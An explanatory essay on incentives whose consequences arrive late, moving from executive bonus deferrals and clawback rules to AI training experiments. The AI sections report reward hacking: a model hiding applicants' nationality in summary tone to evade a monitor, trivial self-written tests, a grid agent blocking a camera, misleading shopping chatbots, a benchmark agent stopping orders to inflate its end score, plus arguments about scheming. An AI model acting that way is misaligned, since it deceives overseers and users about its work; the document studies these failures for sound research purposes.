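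*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies when a principal should pay an agent whose actions have delayed consequences. Waiting lets the principal see more of the results. But the agent may be impatient or need the money sooner, so a later payment has to be larger to be worth as much to the agent.

Suppose that careful maintenance takes effort, and that a manager would want at least 6 in return for it. A neglected machine has a 50% chance of breaking down in each year that it is still running, while a maintained one never breaks down. The company can't observe the maintenance, so it promises a bonus B after t years if there has been no breakdown. If the manager values money a year away at a fraction δ of its amount, maintenance is worth the effort when

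δᵗ × B × (1 − 0.5ᵗ) ≥ 6.

The part in brackets is the chance that neglect would have cost the manager the bonus.

| Bonus paid after | Chance that neglect has caused a breakdown | Smallest bonus that works, δ = 0.9 | Smallest bonus that works, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 2 years | 75% | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 years | 88% | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| 4 years | 94% | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| 5 years | 97% | 10.5 | 18.9 |

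An immediate bonus of any size can't work, because the machine is running either way. If the company doesn't mind when it pays, the cheapest delay is three years for the more patient manager and two years for the less patient one.

Hoffmann and colleagues use a likelihood ratio to measure the information gained by waiting. It compares how probable the results are if the agent did the right thing with how probable they are if the agent did something else. In the example, one year without a breakdown is twice as likely with maintenance as without it, and three such years are eight times as likely. An earlier version of *Only Time Will Tell* shows that if neither side minds risk, the best contract needs at most two payment dates, however the information arrives. If the agent minds risk, the best contract pays only when performance clears a hurdle that rises over time.

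In a 2017 version, Hoffmann and colleagues also find that the wait should be shorter if the agent has a better offer elsewhere. Suppose another employer offers the manager a job worth 6 after subtracting the effort it takes. A bonus of 13.3 paid after one year is worth 12 today to the more patient manager. Subtracting the effort of maintenance leaves 6, which matches the offer. A bonus paid after three years would have to be 16.5 to match it. The company now does best to pay after one year, although it learns less by then.

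Vesting may also need to continue after the job ends. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix, Sadzik and Sannikov, 2012) models a chief executive who can temporarily inflate earnings, and proposes an account of cash and shares that vests gradually, even after retirement. An executive who could sell everything on the last day would lose nothing when the inflated earnings reversed a year later. If a reversal can take two years, some of the pay has to stay at risk for two years after the executive leaves.

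This exposes a retired executive to their successor's decisions, which is a drawback for someone who dislikes risk. But gradual vesting makes less money depend on any one date, whereas a single later date would only postpone the slowdown in investment that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found around vesting.

### Bonuses at British banks

British regulators require banks to defer part of the bonuses of staff whose decisions could materially affect the bank's risks. In *PS21/25* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set the minimum deferral period at four years for all of these staff, down from seven for some senior managers. The regulators had first proposed five years for those managers but chose four after consulting the industry.

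The PRA based its choice partly on how long banks take to discover the results of bad decisions. In its analysis, banks discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. So even a bank that held the whole deferred amount for four years would have paid it out before discovering about 30% of the bad outcomes.

In practice, much of the money is paid sooner, because the deferred part can now vest in instalments from the time of the award. On a bonus of £1 million, the bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000 in all. If that vests in four equal yearly instalments, only £117,000 is still unvested after three years, when more than half of the problems have yet to appear. Under the old rules, a senior manager with a seven-year deferral would have had £600,000 deferred and received the first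 instalment in the third year. With equal instalments, £480,000 would still have been unvested after that payment.

The PRA argues that other rules cover the gap. It expects banks to freeze vesting while they investigate someone, and banks can cut that person's unvested awards from other years. They can also set longer deferrals. But the regulators wanted British banks to compete better for staff, and a bank that imposes a longer wait than its rivals may have to pay more, as in the example of the manager with another offer.

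### The American clawback rules

A clawback is harder to carry out than a holdback because the manager may have spent the money or left the company. In *Clawback Provisions, Executive Pay, and Accounting Manipulation*, Remesal (2018) shows in a model that when clawbacks are hard to enforce, a company that adopts one may do best to also shift pay towards the long term.

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the first general clawback for American public companies. It applies when a company has to restate (correct and reissue) its accounts because misconduct led to a material breach of the reporting rules. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, along with any profits from selling company shares in that period.

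Only the SEC can enforce section 304, and it has seldom done so. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan et al., 2012) notes that companies restated their accounts hundreds of times a year. Yet the SEC waited until July 2009 to use the section against an executive it accused of no other violation. By September 2011 it had brought similar cases over nine more companies and had succeeded five times in total. Chan and colleagues blame the SEC's limited resources and the law's unclear wording, which left open whether the executive had to be personally involved in the misconduct.

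Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. The SEC adopted the resulting regulation, Rule 10D-1, in October 2022. It bars stock exchanges from listing companies that have no policy for recovering pay. Under the rule's text, as reproduced by PwC, a company must recover pay when it has to restate its accounts because of a material breach of the reporting rules. This includes an error too small to matter in each past year, if correcting the accumulated error in the current year would materially distort that year's figures.

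The policy covers pay for the three completed financial years before the company concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that it needed to restate its accounts. If a company with a December year-end reaches that point in March 2027, the policy covers 2024, 2025 and 2026, so an executive can keep an undeserved bonus for 2023.

The executive owes the difference between the pay they received and the pay they would have received under the corrected figures. The calculation ignores tax, so someone who kept 60 of a 100 bonus after tax can owe the full 100. If the pay depended on the share price, the company has to estimate how much the error affected the price. The company can't compensate the executive for the loss, and it can forgo recovery only in a few cases, such as when paying outsiders to help enforce recovery would cost more than the amount owed.

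The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) requires no proof of fault, explaining that executives shouldn't keep pay they would not have received under correct accounts, "regardless of any fault". The rule also covers all executive officers, while section 304 covers two. But it applies only to pay that depends on a financial measure or the share price, so it doesn't cover shares that vest simply because an executive stays in the job.

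Because the rule recovers only the excess, repayment alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a false entry earns an executive an extra 10, and there is a 20% chance that anyone discovers it within the look-back period. The executive then repays 10 one time in five and comes out 8 ahead on average. An additional penalty would have to exceed 40 to make the false entry unprofitable on average. Losing a job or facing prosecution may be a penalty that large.

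### A bonus at Macy's

In April 2024, for example, the department store chain Macy's paid its executives bonuses for 2023 that depended partly on a measure of earnings, CFO Dive reports. Macy's later found that an employee had made false accrual entries to hide delivery expenses, which came to more than $150 million between late 2021 and November 2024, according to Fortune (2024). A person briefed on the investigation told *The Wall Street Journal* that the false entries started after a single accounting mistake, which the employee covered up.

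The correction reduced the 2023 earnings measure by about $81 million. According to a filing quoted in Yahoo Finance's *Macy's claws back over $600K in exec bonuses*, the company recalculated the payout as 51.59% of target instead of 60.47%, so it had overpaid executives by $609,613. If the same percentages applied to everyone covered, the executives had received about $4.15 million and were entitled to keep about $3.54 million, or 85%. Fortune (2025) reports that Macy's still had $352,093 to collect on 1 April 2025, nearly a year after it paid the bonuses.

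Under section 304, the SEC would have had to link the restatement to misconduct, and could have pursued only two of the executives. The executives owed the excess under Rule 10D-1 whether or not they knew about the false entries. The rule didn't cover bonuses for 2021 and 2022, because it applies only to pay received after the exchanges' new standards took effect in late 2023.

### Damage that needs no correction

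A company restates its accounts when they were wrong. If a manager skipped a repair and the accounts correctly showed the lower spending, the company has nothing to restate, however much the repair later costs.

At the parts maker from the first section, the manager gets a bonus if profit for the December quarter reaches 25. The company could have a clawback like Rule 10D-1, which would apply if someone later found accounting errors. Alternatively, it could hold the bonus until April and pay it only if profit for the six months to March reached 40, the amount the company would earn if the manager did nothing unusual.

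| What the manager does in December | Six-month profit | With the clawback | With the holdback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships the January order early at full price | 40 | Keeps the bonus | Gets the bonus |
| Ships it early with a discount of 3 | 37 | Keeps the bonus | Loses the bonus |
| Falsely records a doubtful fee, which the customer pays in January | 40 | Loses the bonus | Gets the bonus |
| Skips the repair | 36 | Keeps the bonus | Loses the bonus |

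The clawback catches only the false entry. The holdback catches the two moves that cost the company money, but it misses the false entry because the customer did pay in the end. Neither catches the full-price shipment, which earned a bonus without bringing in any extra business. The holdback can also punish an honest manager, since losing a customer in February would also bring six-month profit below 40.

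Even a record that turns out to be wrong won't always trigger the clawback. Accountants restate past accounts to correct errors, but when an honest estimate proves mistaken, they adjust the current period instead. If the manager had good reason in December to expect payment and the customer then went bankrupt, the company would write off the fee without restating anything. To recover the bonus, the company would need evidence that the entry was unjustified when the manager made it.

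A broader trigger could cover the skipped repair. British banks, for example, can cut unvested bonuses after a failure of risk management, even if the accounts were correct. But someone then has to decide whether a loss came from poor management or bad luck, while the American calculation can mostly be done from the corrected figures alone.

### Few recoveries so far

Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*, reports counts by the analyst Olga Usvyatsky of what American companies disclosed in the first half of each year.

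| First half of | Corrected an error in past accounts | Analysed whether to recover pay | Disclosed a clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 206 | 29 | 2 |
| 2025 | 169 | 70 | 6 |
| 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

Another four companies hadn't finished their analysis when they filed in 2026.

Many corrections have no effect on pay. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025) describes about 30 companies' explanations for recovering nothing. About 53% of the companies said the error hadn't affected the measures they used to set pay. Others had awarded no performance-based pay for the years in question.

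Boards also seem to apply the rule unevenly. Cooley (2024) describes a study of corrections in 2024 that found some companies analysed whether to recover pay after an error, while others with fairly similar errors did not. The low number of clawbacks therefore doesn't show that executives almost always earned their bonuses.

On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed a broad revision of its rules on disclosing executive pay, including those on clawbacks, so the information available about enforcement may soon change. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) doesn't list Rule 10D-1 itself among the rules it would amend. The current disclosure requirements stay in force for now, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) points out.

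### Companies that chose a clawback

Most of the evidence on clawbacks comes from companies that adopted them before they had to. According to Biddle, Chan and Joo's *Do Clawback Adoptions Influence Capital Investments?*, the number of American listed companies with clawback policies rose from 19 in 2005 to 1,032 in 2012. These policies usually applied only in cases of misconduct, so they were weaker than Rule 10D-1, but a company's board could enforce them without waiting for the SEC.

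In the 2012 study, Chan and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare companies that adopted clawbacks with companies that had none. The likelihood of a misstatement fell significantly more at the adopters. Their share prices also began to respond more strongly to earnings news, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Auditors charged the adopters lower fees, finished their reports sooner and were less likely to find serious weaknesses in the companies' financial controls.

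Companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks, which makes the effect of clawbacks hard to isolate. A company with careful accountants has little to fear from a clawback and may adopt one to advertise its honesty. It would then have fewer misstatements than other companies even if the clawback had no effect. Chan and colleagues' comparison of changes accounts for differences between companies that stay constant, and they found no sign that adopters had been less prone to misstatement beforehand. But the comparison can't rule out the effect of something else that changed at the same time. If a new board adopts a clawback and also replaces the finance team, the number of errors could fall entirely because of the new team.

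Restatements are also a flawed measure of accuracy, because a restatement triggers the clawback. Suppose 10 companies out of 100 have errors in their accounts and 8 normally correct them. If a clawback makes two executives resist a correction, the number of restatements falls by a quarter, but the accounts contain just as many errors. The finance scholar Diane Denis raised this objection to the 2012 study. Brink, Grenier and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment by Jonathan Pyzoha which found that executives are sometimes less willing to restate when a clawback exists. Executives with more incentive pay were less likely to accept a restatement proposed by a lower-quality auditor, but more likely to accept one from a higher-quality auditor.

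Other measures give some support to the finding that reporting improved. Biddle and colleagues cite deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, who found that adopters met or just beat analysts' forecasts less often. Reluctance to restate can't easily explain this result, because it doesn't depend on counting restatements.

Clawbacks can improve a company's accounts without reducing boundary shifting. In a 2015 paper in *The Accounting Review*, Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu found that companies that adopted clawbacks reduced accrual manipulation but increased real activities manipulation. This second kind of manipulation includes cutting research, and lowering prices or offering easier credit to speed up sales, according to an American Accounting Association summary. The change was stronger at companies that investors expected to grow quickly and at those with many short-term institutional shareholders. The association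 reports that profits and share prices rose at first but fell in later years, which is consistent with managers having raised current profits at the expense of later ones.

This resembles the switch after Sarbanes-Oxley, but that law affected the whole market at once. These companies adopted clawbacks in different years, so a recession or a stock market crash is a less likely explanation. The selection problem remains, because a company under pressure from its shareholders might both adopt a clawback to reassure them and cut research to raise profits. The study also has to separate normal from abnormal spending, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier.

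Biddle and colleagues suggest that the cuts in research were part of a wider change in investment. They compared 463 clawback adopters between 2005 and 2012 with similar companies, and found that adopters moved money from research into buildings and equipment. Accounting rules give managers a reason to do this. Spending $10 on research usually lowers this year's profit by $10, while spending it on a machine that lasts ten years lowers it by about $1. Adopters also became more likely to spend more on buildings and equipment than their opportunities seemed to justify. Total investment may therefore have fallen by less than research spending did, but the money may have gone to worse projects.

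### Companies that had no choice

The mandatory rule allows a better test, because companies without a clawback policy had to adopt one. Michael Dambra, Andrea Pawliczek and Bryce Schonberger compared these companies with those that already had one, using data from 2019 to 2024. According to the Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025), the newly affected companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and released their earnings sooner. Their share prices rose about 1–2% around the SEC's main announcements.

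The researchers did not find that boards raised executives' pay to make up for the risk of a clawback, or based less of it on performance, as critics had expected them to. Some companies even added performance measures to their chief executive's pay plan.

The comparison probably understates the rule's effect, because companies with older policies also had to strengthen them. For example, policies that allowed clawbacks only after misconduct had to drop that condition. The two groups may also have been following different trends before the rule, since only one had chosen to adopt a clawback.

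Audit fees fell in the study of voluntary clawbacks, which Chan and colleagues took to mean that auditors saw less risk. Fees rose in the study of mandatory clawbacks, and Dambra and colleagues took this to mean that companies were investing in accuracy. Both explanations are plausible, but if either change can be read as a good sign, audit fees are a poor measure of whether clawbacks work. Restatements would be more direct evidence, though Schonberger notes that they often take years to surface. Neither measure would show whether a manager had responded to the rule by skipping maintenance.

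## Controlled experiments that vary an AI agent's horizon

Researchers can train the same AI agent twice with different horizons, whereas a company can't rerun a year with a different closing date. They can also keep the task the same and vary only the time of evaluation. Most of the experiments below weren't designed to study boundary shifting, so the reader needs to know what, if anything, happened after scoring stopped in each one.

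### A clock and a cut-off

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo and colleagues compared agents that knew how much time remained with agents that didn't. In one of their tasks, the Last Moment problem, an agent can get a positive return only by timing its action to the end of the episode. The agent starts in a safe place where it receives no reward. It can jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and a penalty of 1 at every later step. If episodes last ten steps, jumping at the first step gives a return of 1 − 9 = −8. Jumping at the tenth gives 1, because the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that knows the remaining time can learn to wait nine steps and then jump, while an agent that doesn't know it does best to stay where it is.

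A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned similar behavior in a standard task not designed to elicit it. The robot earned reward for moving forward, and its episodes lasted 300 steps. Given the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Without the time input, the robot didn't learn to throw itself forward at the end.

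Hiding the clock is still a poor remedy. Across 19 simulated control tasks, agents generally learned better and more reliably with the clock than without it. The same situation leads to very different returns depending on how near the end is, and an agent without a clock can learn only the average. It may also be able to work out the time from other clues, such as how far it has travelled.

Pardo and colleagues also tested their form of terminal value, the estimate of later rewards added at the cut-off. Many algorithms learn the value of a situation by moving their estimate towards a target,

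target = r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward just received and V(s′) is the estimated value of the situation that follows. At the end of an episode, a common practice is to use r alone. Pardo and colleagues keep the second term unless the task itself has ended, as when the robot falls.

Suppose a lunge at the last step earns 5 and leaves the robot toppling, with a future worth nothing, while a normal hop earns 2 and leaves it upright, with a future worth 100. With r alone, the lunge scores higher, 5 to 2. When the second term is added with γ at 0.99, the hop scores higher, 101 to 5. After training this way on episodes of 200 steps, the robot could keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

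So short training episodes don't have to produce short-sighted behaviour. But hopping is an easy case, because it looks much the same at step 200 as at step 200,000. If a skipped repair causes trouble only after 10,000 steps, an agent that always starts with a new machine and trains in 200-step episodes never sees it and can't include it in its estimate. Pardo and colleagues advise starting episodes from varied situations so that the agent explores enough. In the repair example, some episodes would have to start with a badly worn machine.

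### Short-sighted agents that work for later rounds

A developer might instead want an agent to ignore later windows, for example so that it has no reason to hold back results now to get easier targets later. Setting the discount factor γ to zero should achieve this, because it gives no weight to any reward after the current one. However, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this sometimes fails.

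Their agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, with these rewards:

| Action in the previous round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5, whatever happened before, and raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, but an agent that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect.

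A standard learning algorithm with γ set to zero learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%. In large populations the agents often cooperated, although the rewards and γ had not changed.

One reason agents cooperated is that the selection step can reflect rewards further in the future than the agents consider. But agents also cooperated when selection took place after every round, too soon to reflect later rewards. Krueger and colleagues think that selection then favored cooperators because of a correlation between rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it looks successful because it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

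The same thing could happen without a population. Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its previous action, so its experience is mostly of cooperating twice in a row, which earns 0, or defecting twice in a row, which earns −0.5. Cooperating can then seem as good as defecting, even though it earns less in any given round.

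These results qualify the earlier point that an agent trained on separate episodes has no incentive to hold back. If a developer keeps the versions with the best record over many rounds of target-setting, that selection could favour an agent that holds back. *Non-myopia stories*, a later essay on how agents might come to care about more than the current episode, suggests that engineers' ordinary tuning of training settings is a weak form of such selection. It is unclear whether it is strong enough to matter.

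Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to the next agent to arrive. In the game, this usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, but with ten agents and selection after every round, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. It would be a poor fix for neglected maintenance, because an agent about to move has even less reason to look after the machine.

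### Selling the stock or valuing it

A newer trading experiment has counterparts to both of Pardo and colleagues' ideas, the clock and the credit for what comes after the cut-off. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained an agent as a market maker, which offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The agent's inputs included the time, and it made a decision every 30 seconds in a simulated market that ran for ten minutes.

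The researchers compared two rules for the agent's final position. Under the strict rule, the agent had to close the whole position at once at the prices other traders were offering. Under the looser rule, it could keep a position of up to half the volume it could place at one time, which was valued at the mid-price, halfway between the best buying and selling prices.

Average profit was 4% to 11% higher under the looser rule in all three simulated markets and for both order sizes. Profit also varied slightly more, because the agent kept stock whose price could move.

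Some of the gain comes from how the agents were scored. Cheridito and Weiss scored each agent under its own end rule, and an agent that has to sell immediately gets less than the mid-price. The best bid and ask were usually one tick (the smallest price step) apart, so valuing a lot (the smallest tradable quantity) at the mid-price instead of selling it usually adds half a tick. The smaller agent could place two lots and keep one. Averaged over both lots, the rule adds 0.25 ticks, but the agent's scores rose by 0.39 to 0.60. The rest may come from moments when the bid and ask were further apart, or from better trading earlier. Scoring both agents under the same end rule would help show how much their behaviour had changed.

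The reward design also shows why the last valuation matters more than the earlier ones. At every step, the agent received credit for any change in the market value of its stock, which gave it quicker feedback. Over the whole episode, these credits cancel except for the value of the stock the agent still holds at the end, which is zero if it has to sell everything. Small errors in the interim valuations may slow learning, but an error in the final one changes what the agent is rewarded for.

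### One step at a time

The credit at the end of a window can also come from a person. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the window to a single step and have an overseer supply all the foresight. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) Training works like this:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, judges how useful that step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't see what happens next.
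3. Training adjusts the agent to raise the immediate reward plus this approval.
4. Rewards from later steps don't affect how training treats this one.

Instead of the whole return, MONA maximises only r(t) + A(t), where A(t) is the approval.

In the earlier repair example, the repair lowers reward by 4 now and prevents a loss of 10 later. If the overseer expects this benefit and gives an approval of 10, the repair scores 6 and the agent learns to do it. If the overseer knows nothing about the machine and gives 0, the agent learns to skip it. Under MONA, the agent's treatment of later losses therefore depends on how well the overseer foresees them, so boundary shifting is still possible.

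MONA removes the incentive to set up a trick at one step and collect the reward at a later one. Farquhar and colleagues call this behavior multi-step reward hacking, and they tested for it in three tasks, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

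In the second task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA agent performed about as well as possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

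The third task was a small grid world that let them vary the horizon directly. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. If the agent first blocked the camera with one box, it could push both boxes in and earn 2. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, but it learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval there was a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

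This works only if approval is a prediction. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the outcome of that decision became the approval. The agent soon went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone. This is a problem for applying holdbacks from managers' pay to AI agents, because waiting for results also rewards any trick that makes the results look good.

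It is still an open question how far results can influence approval before the protection disappears. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies this by reproducing the grid-world experiment and using approval learned by a model.

The main drawback of MONA is that an agent can't learn a good strategy unless the overseer recognises it as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, both for this reason and because they thought monitoring could still catch most cheating by those systems.

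The method also can't prevent a trick that fits into one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. The agent may also learn to make its steps look more useful to the overseer than they are. Nothing in the three tasks continued after the episode, so the results don't show whether a MONA agent would leave its owner with fewer problems later.

### Feedback after the consequences

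Chatbots often learn from ratings that people give right after a conversation. If the conversation was about what to buy, people give the rating before they know how the purchase will turn out, so it partly depends on what they expect. The chatbot can raise the rating by making the product sound better than it is.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rating in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation). The chatbot gives its advice, and a simulated customer decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, for example whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted. After this simulation, an evaluator, also a language model in these experiments, judges which of two such interactions was better.

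Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. If the model that simulates the outcome isn't given the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The incentive would return if the chatbot's claims could influence the simulation.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the same language model on 200 people. One version was trained with immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

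| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

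This experiment is close to the retraining test described in the first section. The two chatbots started from the same model and faced the same kind of shop, but they received their training feedback at different times. The one trained on immediate feedback left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. The chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those could not have told which one was misleading its customers.

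The training's effect also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, where a higher score is better, the model scored 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.50 after training with hindsight and 0.43 after training with immediate feedback.

The shop is a simple case, though, because one piece of information settles whether the purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. An evaluator who sees a simulated month of a business might still not notice that nobody made a needed repair.

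Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can reward tricks that the evaluator doesn't understand, as it did in their loan task. They prefer to judge actions by foresight and handle misleading answers another way. The disagreement is partly about which failure to worry about. MONA can't prevent a false claim about a television, because the claim takes only one step, but hindsight exposes it. The hidden signal in the loan summary takes two steps, and an evaluator who saw only that the loans performed well would approve of it. Hindsight seems better for a skipped repair if the breakdown appears in the simulation, because the overseer then doesn't have to predict it.

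### Paying traders to wait

An agent may also avoid a distant payoff because it has a better use for its money in the meantime. Maresca (2026) studied this in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, using traders built on the language model GPT-5.2. Maresca did not retrain the model, so any difference in behaviour came from the information about the market in the traders' instructions.

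In each market, ten traders started with $10,000 each and traded two kinds of contract, one that paid $1 if an event happened and one that paid $1 if it didn't. The traders didn't know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%, but each could estimate it from a private sample of 200 draws. The contracts would settle in either four days or two years. Over two years, money kept out of contracts could earn a safe 8%, or an expected 20% in a riskier investment. Over four days, both returns were close to zero.

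Suppose a trader thinks a contract has a 95% chance of paying out and can buy it for 94 cents. The expected gain is about 1.1%, a good return over four days but much worse than a safe 8% over two years. If the market also pays 8% interest on the value of the contract, the expected return rises to about 9%, and buying makes sense again. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination of delay and interest.

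| Time to settlement | Interest on contracts | Average price error (percentage points) | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 | 16.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 | 74.4% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 | 61.6% |

Interest removed about 83% of the delay's effect on price accuracy and 78% of its effect on how much the traders invested. The accuracy figure is much less reliable. Delay increased the price error by only 0.72 percentage points, while Maresca's theoretical model predicted roughly 6. Interest reduced the error by an estimated 0.60 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, so it may have removed nearly all of the effect on accuracy or only a small part of it.

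The traders' reluctance to invest for two years wasn't boundary shifting, because their goal was to maximise final wealth and every payoff counted, however late. They had a good reason to prefer other investments, and interest addressed it. If scoring had stopped after one year, interest paid at the end of the second would have made no difference.

### Could longer episodes create longer goals?

Training on longer episodes would make an agent's score reflect more of the later bad effects of its actions. Carlsmith considers the danger that the agent might also come to care about what happens after the episode ends. Such an agent could have a reason to scheme, that is, to behave well in training in order to gain power later.

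Developers may deliberately give agents goals that extend beyond their training episodes. Training a model on thousands of year-long attempts to raise a company's profit would take too long, so a developer could instead use short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to raise profit over the year. This resembles the approval in MONA. The agent might just learn to please the assessor, but Carlsmith points out that if the training works as intended, the agent will care about results well beyond its episodes. An assessor guessing about the future will also find it harder to tell a good long-term goal from a harmful one that leads to the same behaviour today.

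The effect would be less direct with long episodes. Carlsmith's most concrete argument is that an agent trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences and predicts them better. Training would then have to change less to give the agent goals that extend past the month. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that an agent trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes.

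*Non-myopia stories* adds that a goal with no end date may be simpler, and therefore easier to learn, than one that stops at 11:59 tonight. This is a reason to expect such goals after any kind of training, but not to expect more of them from longer episodes. As Carlsmith notes, it isn't clear that "five minutes" is a simpler limit than "a month".

The counterargument is that training on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about anything after the month. Training penalises the agent for giving up reward within the month for a later benefit, just as it would penalise an agent with five-minute episodes for giving up reward to gain something ten minutes later. Carlsmith accepts this, with one exception. An agent that already cares about the distant future and understands how training works may pursue reward during the episode so that training doesn't change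 its goals.

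## AI agents running simulated businesses

Several benchmarks give an AI agent a simulated company to run for a year or more, then score it on what the company has at the end. The agents are language models that read reports, set prices and place orders through software tools. They usually know the end date, so they can plan for it.

### What CEO Arena counts

Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, put eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and some stock of three products, and its agent can revise its decisions once a week. The score is

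final cash + value of remaining stock − $516,000,

where $516,000 is the starting cash plus the value of the starting stock. Stock counts at a clearance price of about 31% of what it cost, and this includes units the company has paid for but not yet received. For example, the middle product costs $48 to buy and initially sells for $75, but a unit left over on day 500 adds only $15.

The company's brand, capacity to fill orders, product knowledge and unfinished research projects add nothing to the score. Some of these would be worth a lot to an owner who kept the business. Product knowledge, for example, fades so slowly that about 80% of it would remain after 500 days without further spending. The largest research project costs $75,000 and typically takes 150 days, so one started after day 350 will probably finish too late to help the score. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the end date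 gives agents an incentive to avoid late investments.

The agents' instructions give the score as the sole objective and warn that projects, knowledge and capacity have no separate value at the end. They also tell the agents to compare an investment's payback period with the number of days remaining, so the agents don't have to work out for themselves that the end date matters.

### The last ten days of one company

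OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, about $117,000 over 24 runs. In one of its middling runs, it set the reorder targets for all three products to zero on day 490, effective the next day. Over the last ten days, the company bought no stock, sold goods for $39,775, and paid $5,840 in other costs, so its cash rose from $549,476 to $583,411.

At the starting prices of $40 to $135, sales of that size would take about 300 to 1,000 units, so the company must have had several hundred in the warehouse or on the way. By day 500 it had 53 units left, worth $817 at clearance prices, and none on order. The final score was $68,228.

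Most of the extra cash came from selling stock without replacing it. If Astra was still charging roughly the starting prices, the goods it sold had cost about $25,000, so only about $8,500 of the $33,900 increase in cash over the ten days was profit. Replacing every unit would have cost another $25,000, and the new stock would have added only about $8,000 to the score. Stopping the orders therefore raised the score by roughly $17,000, a quarter of the final total.

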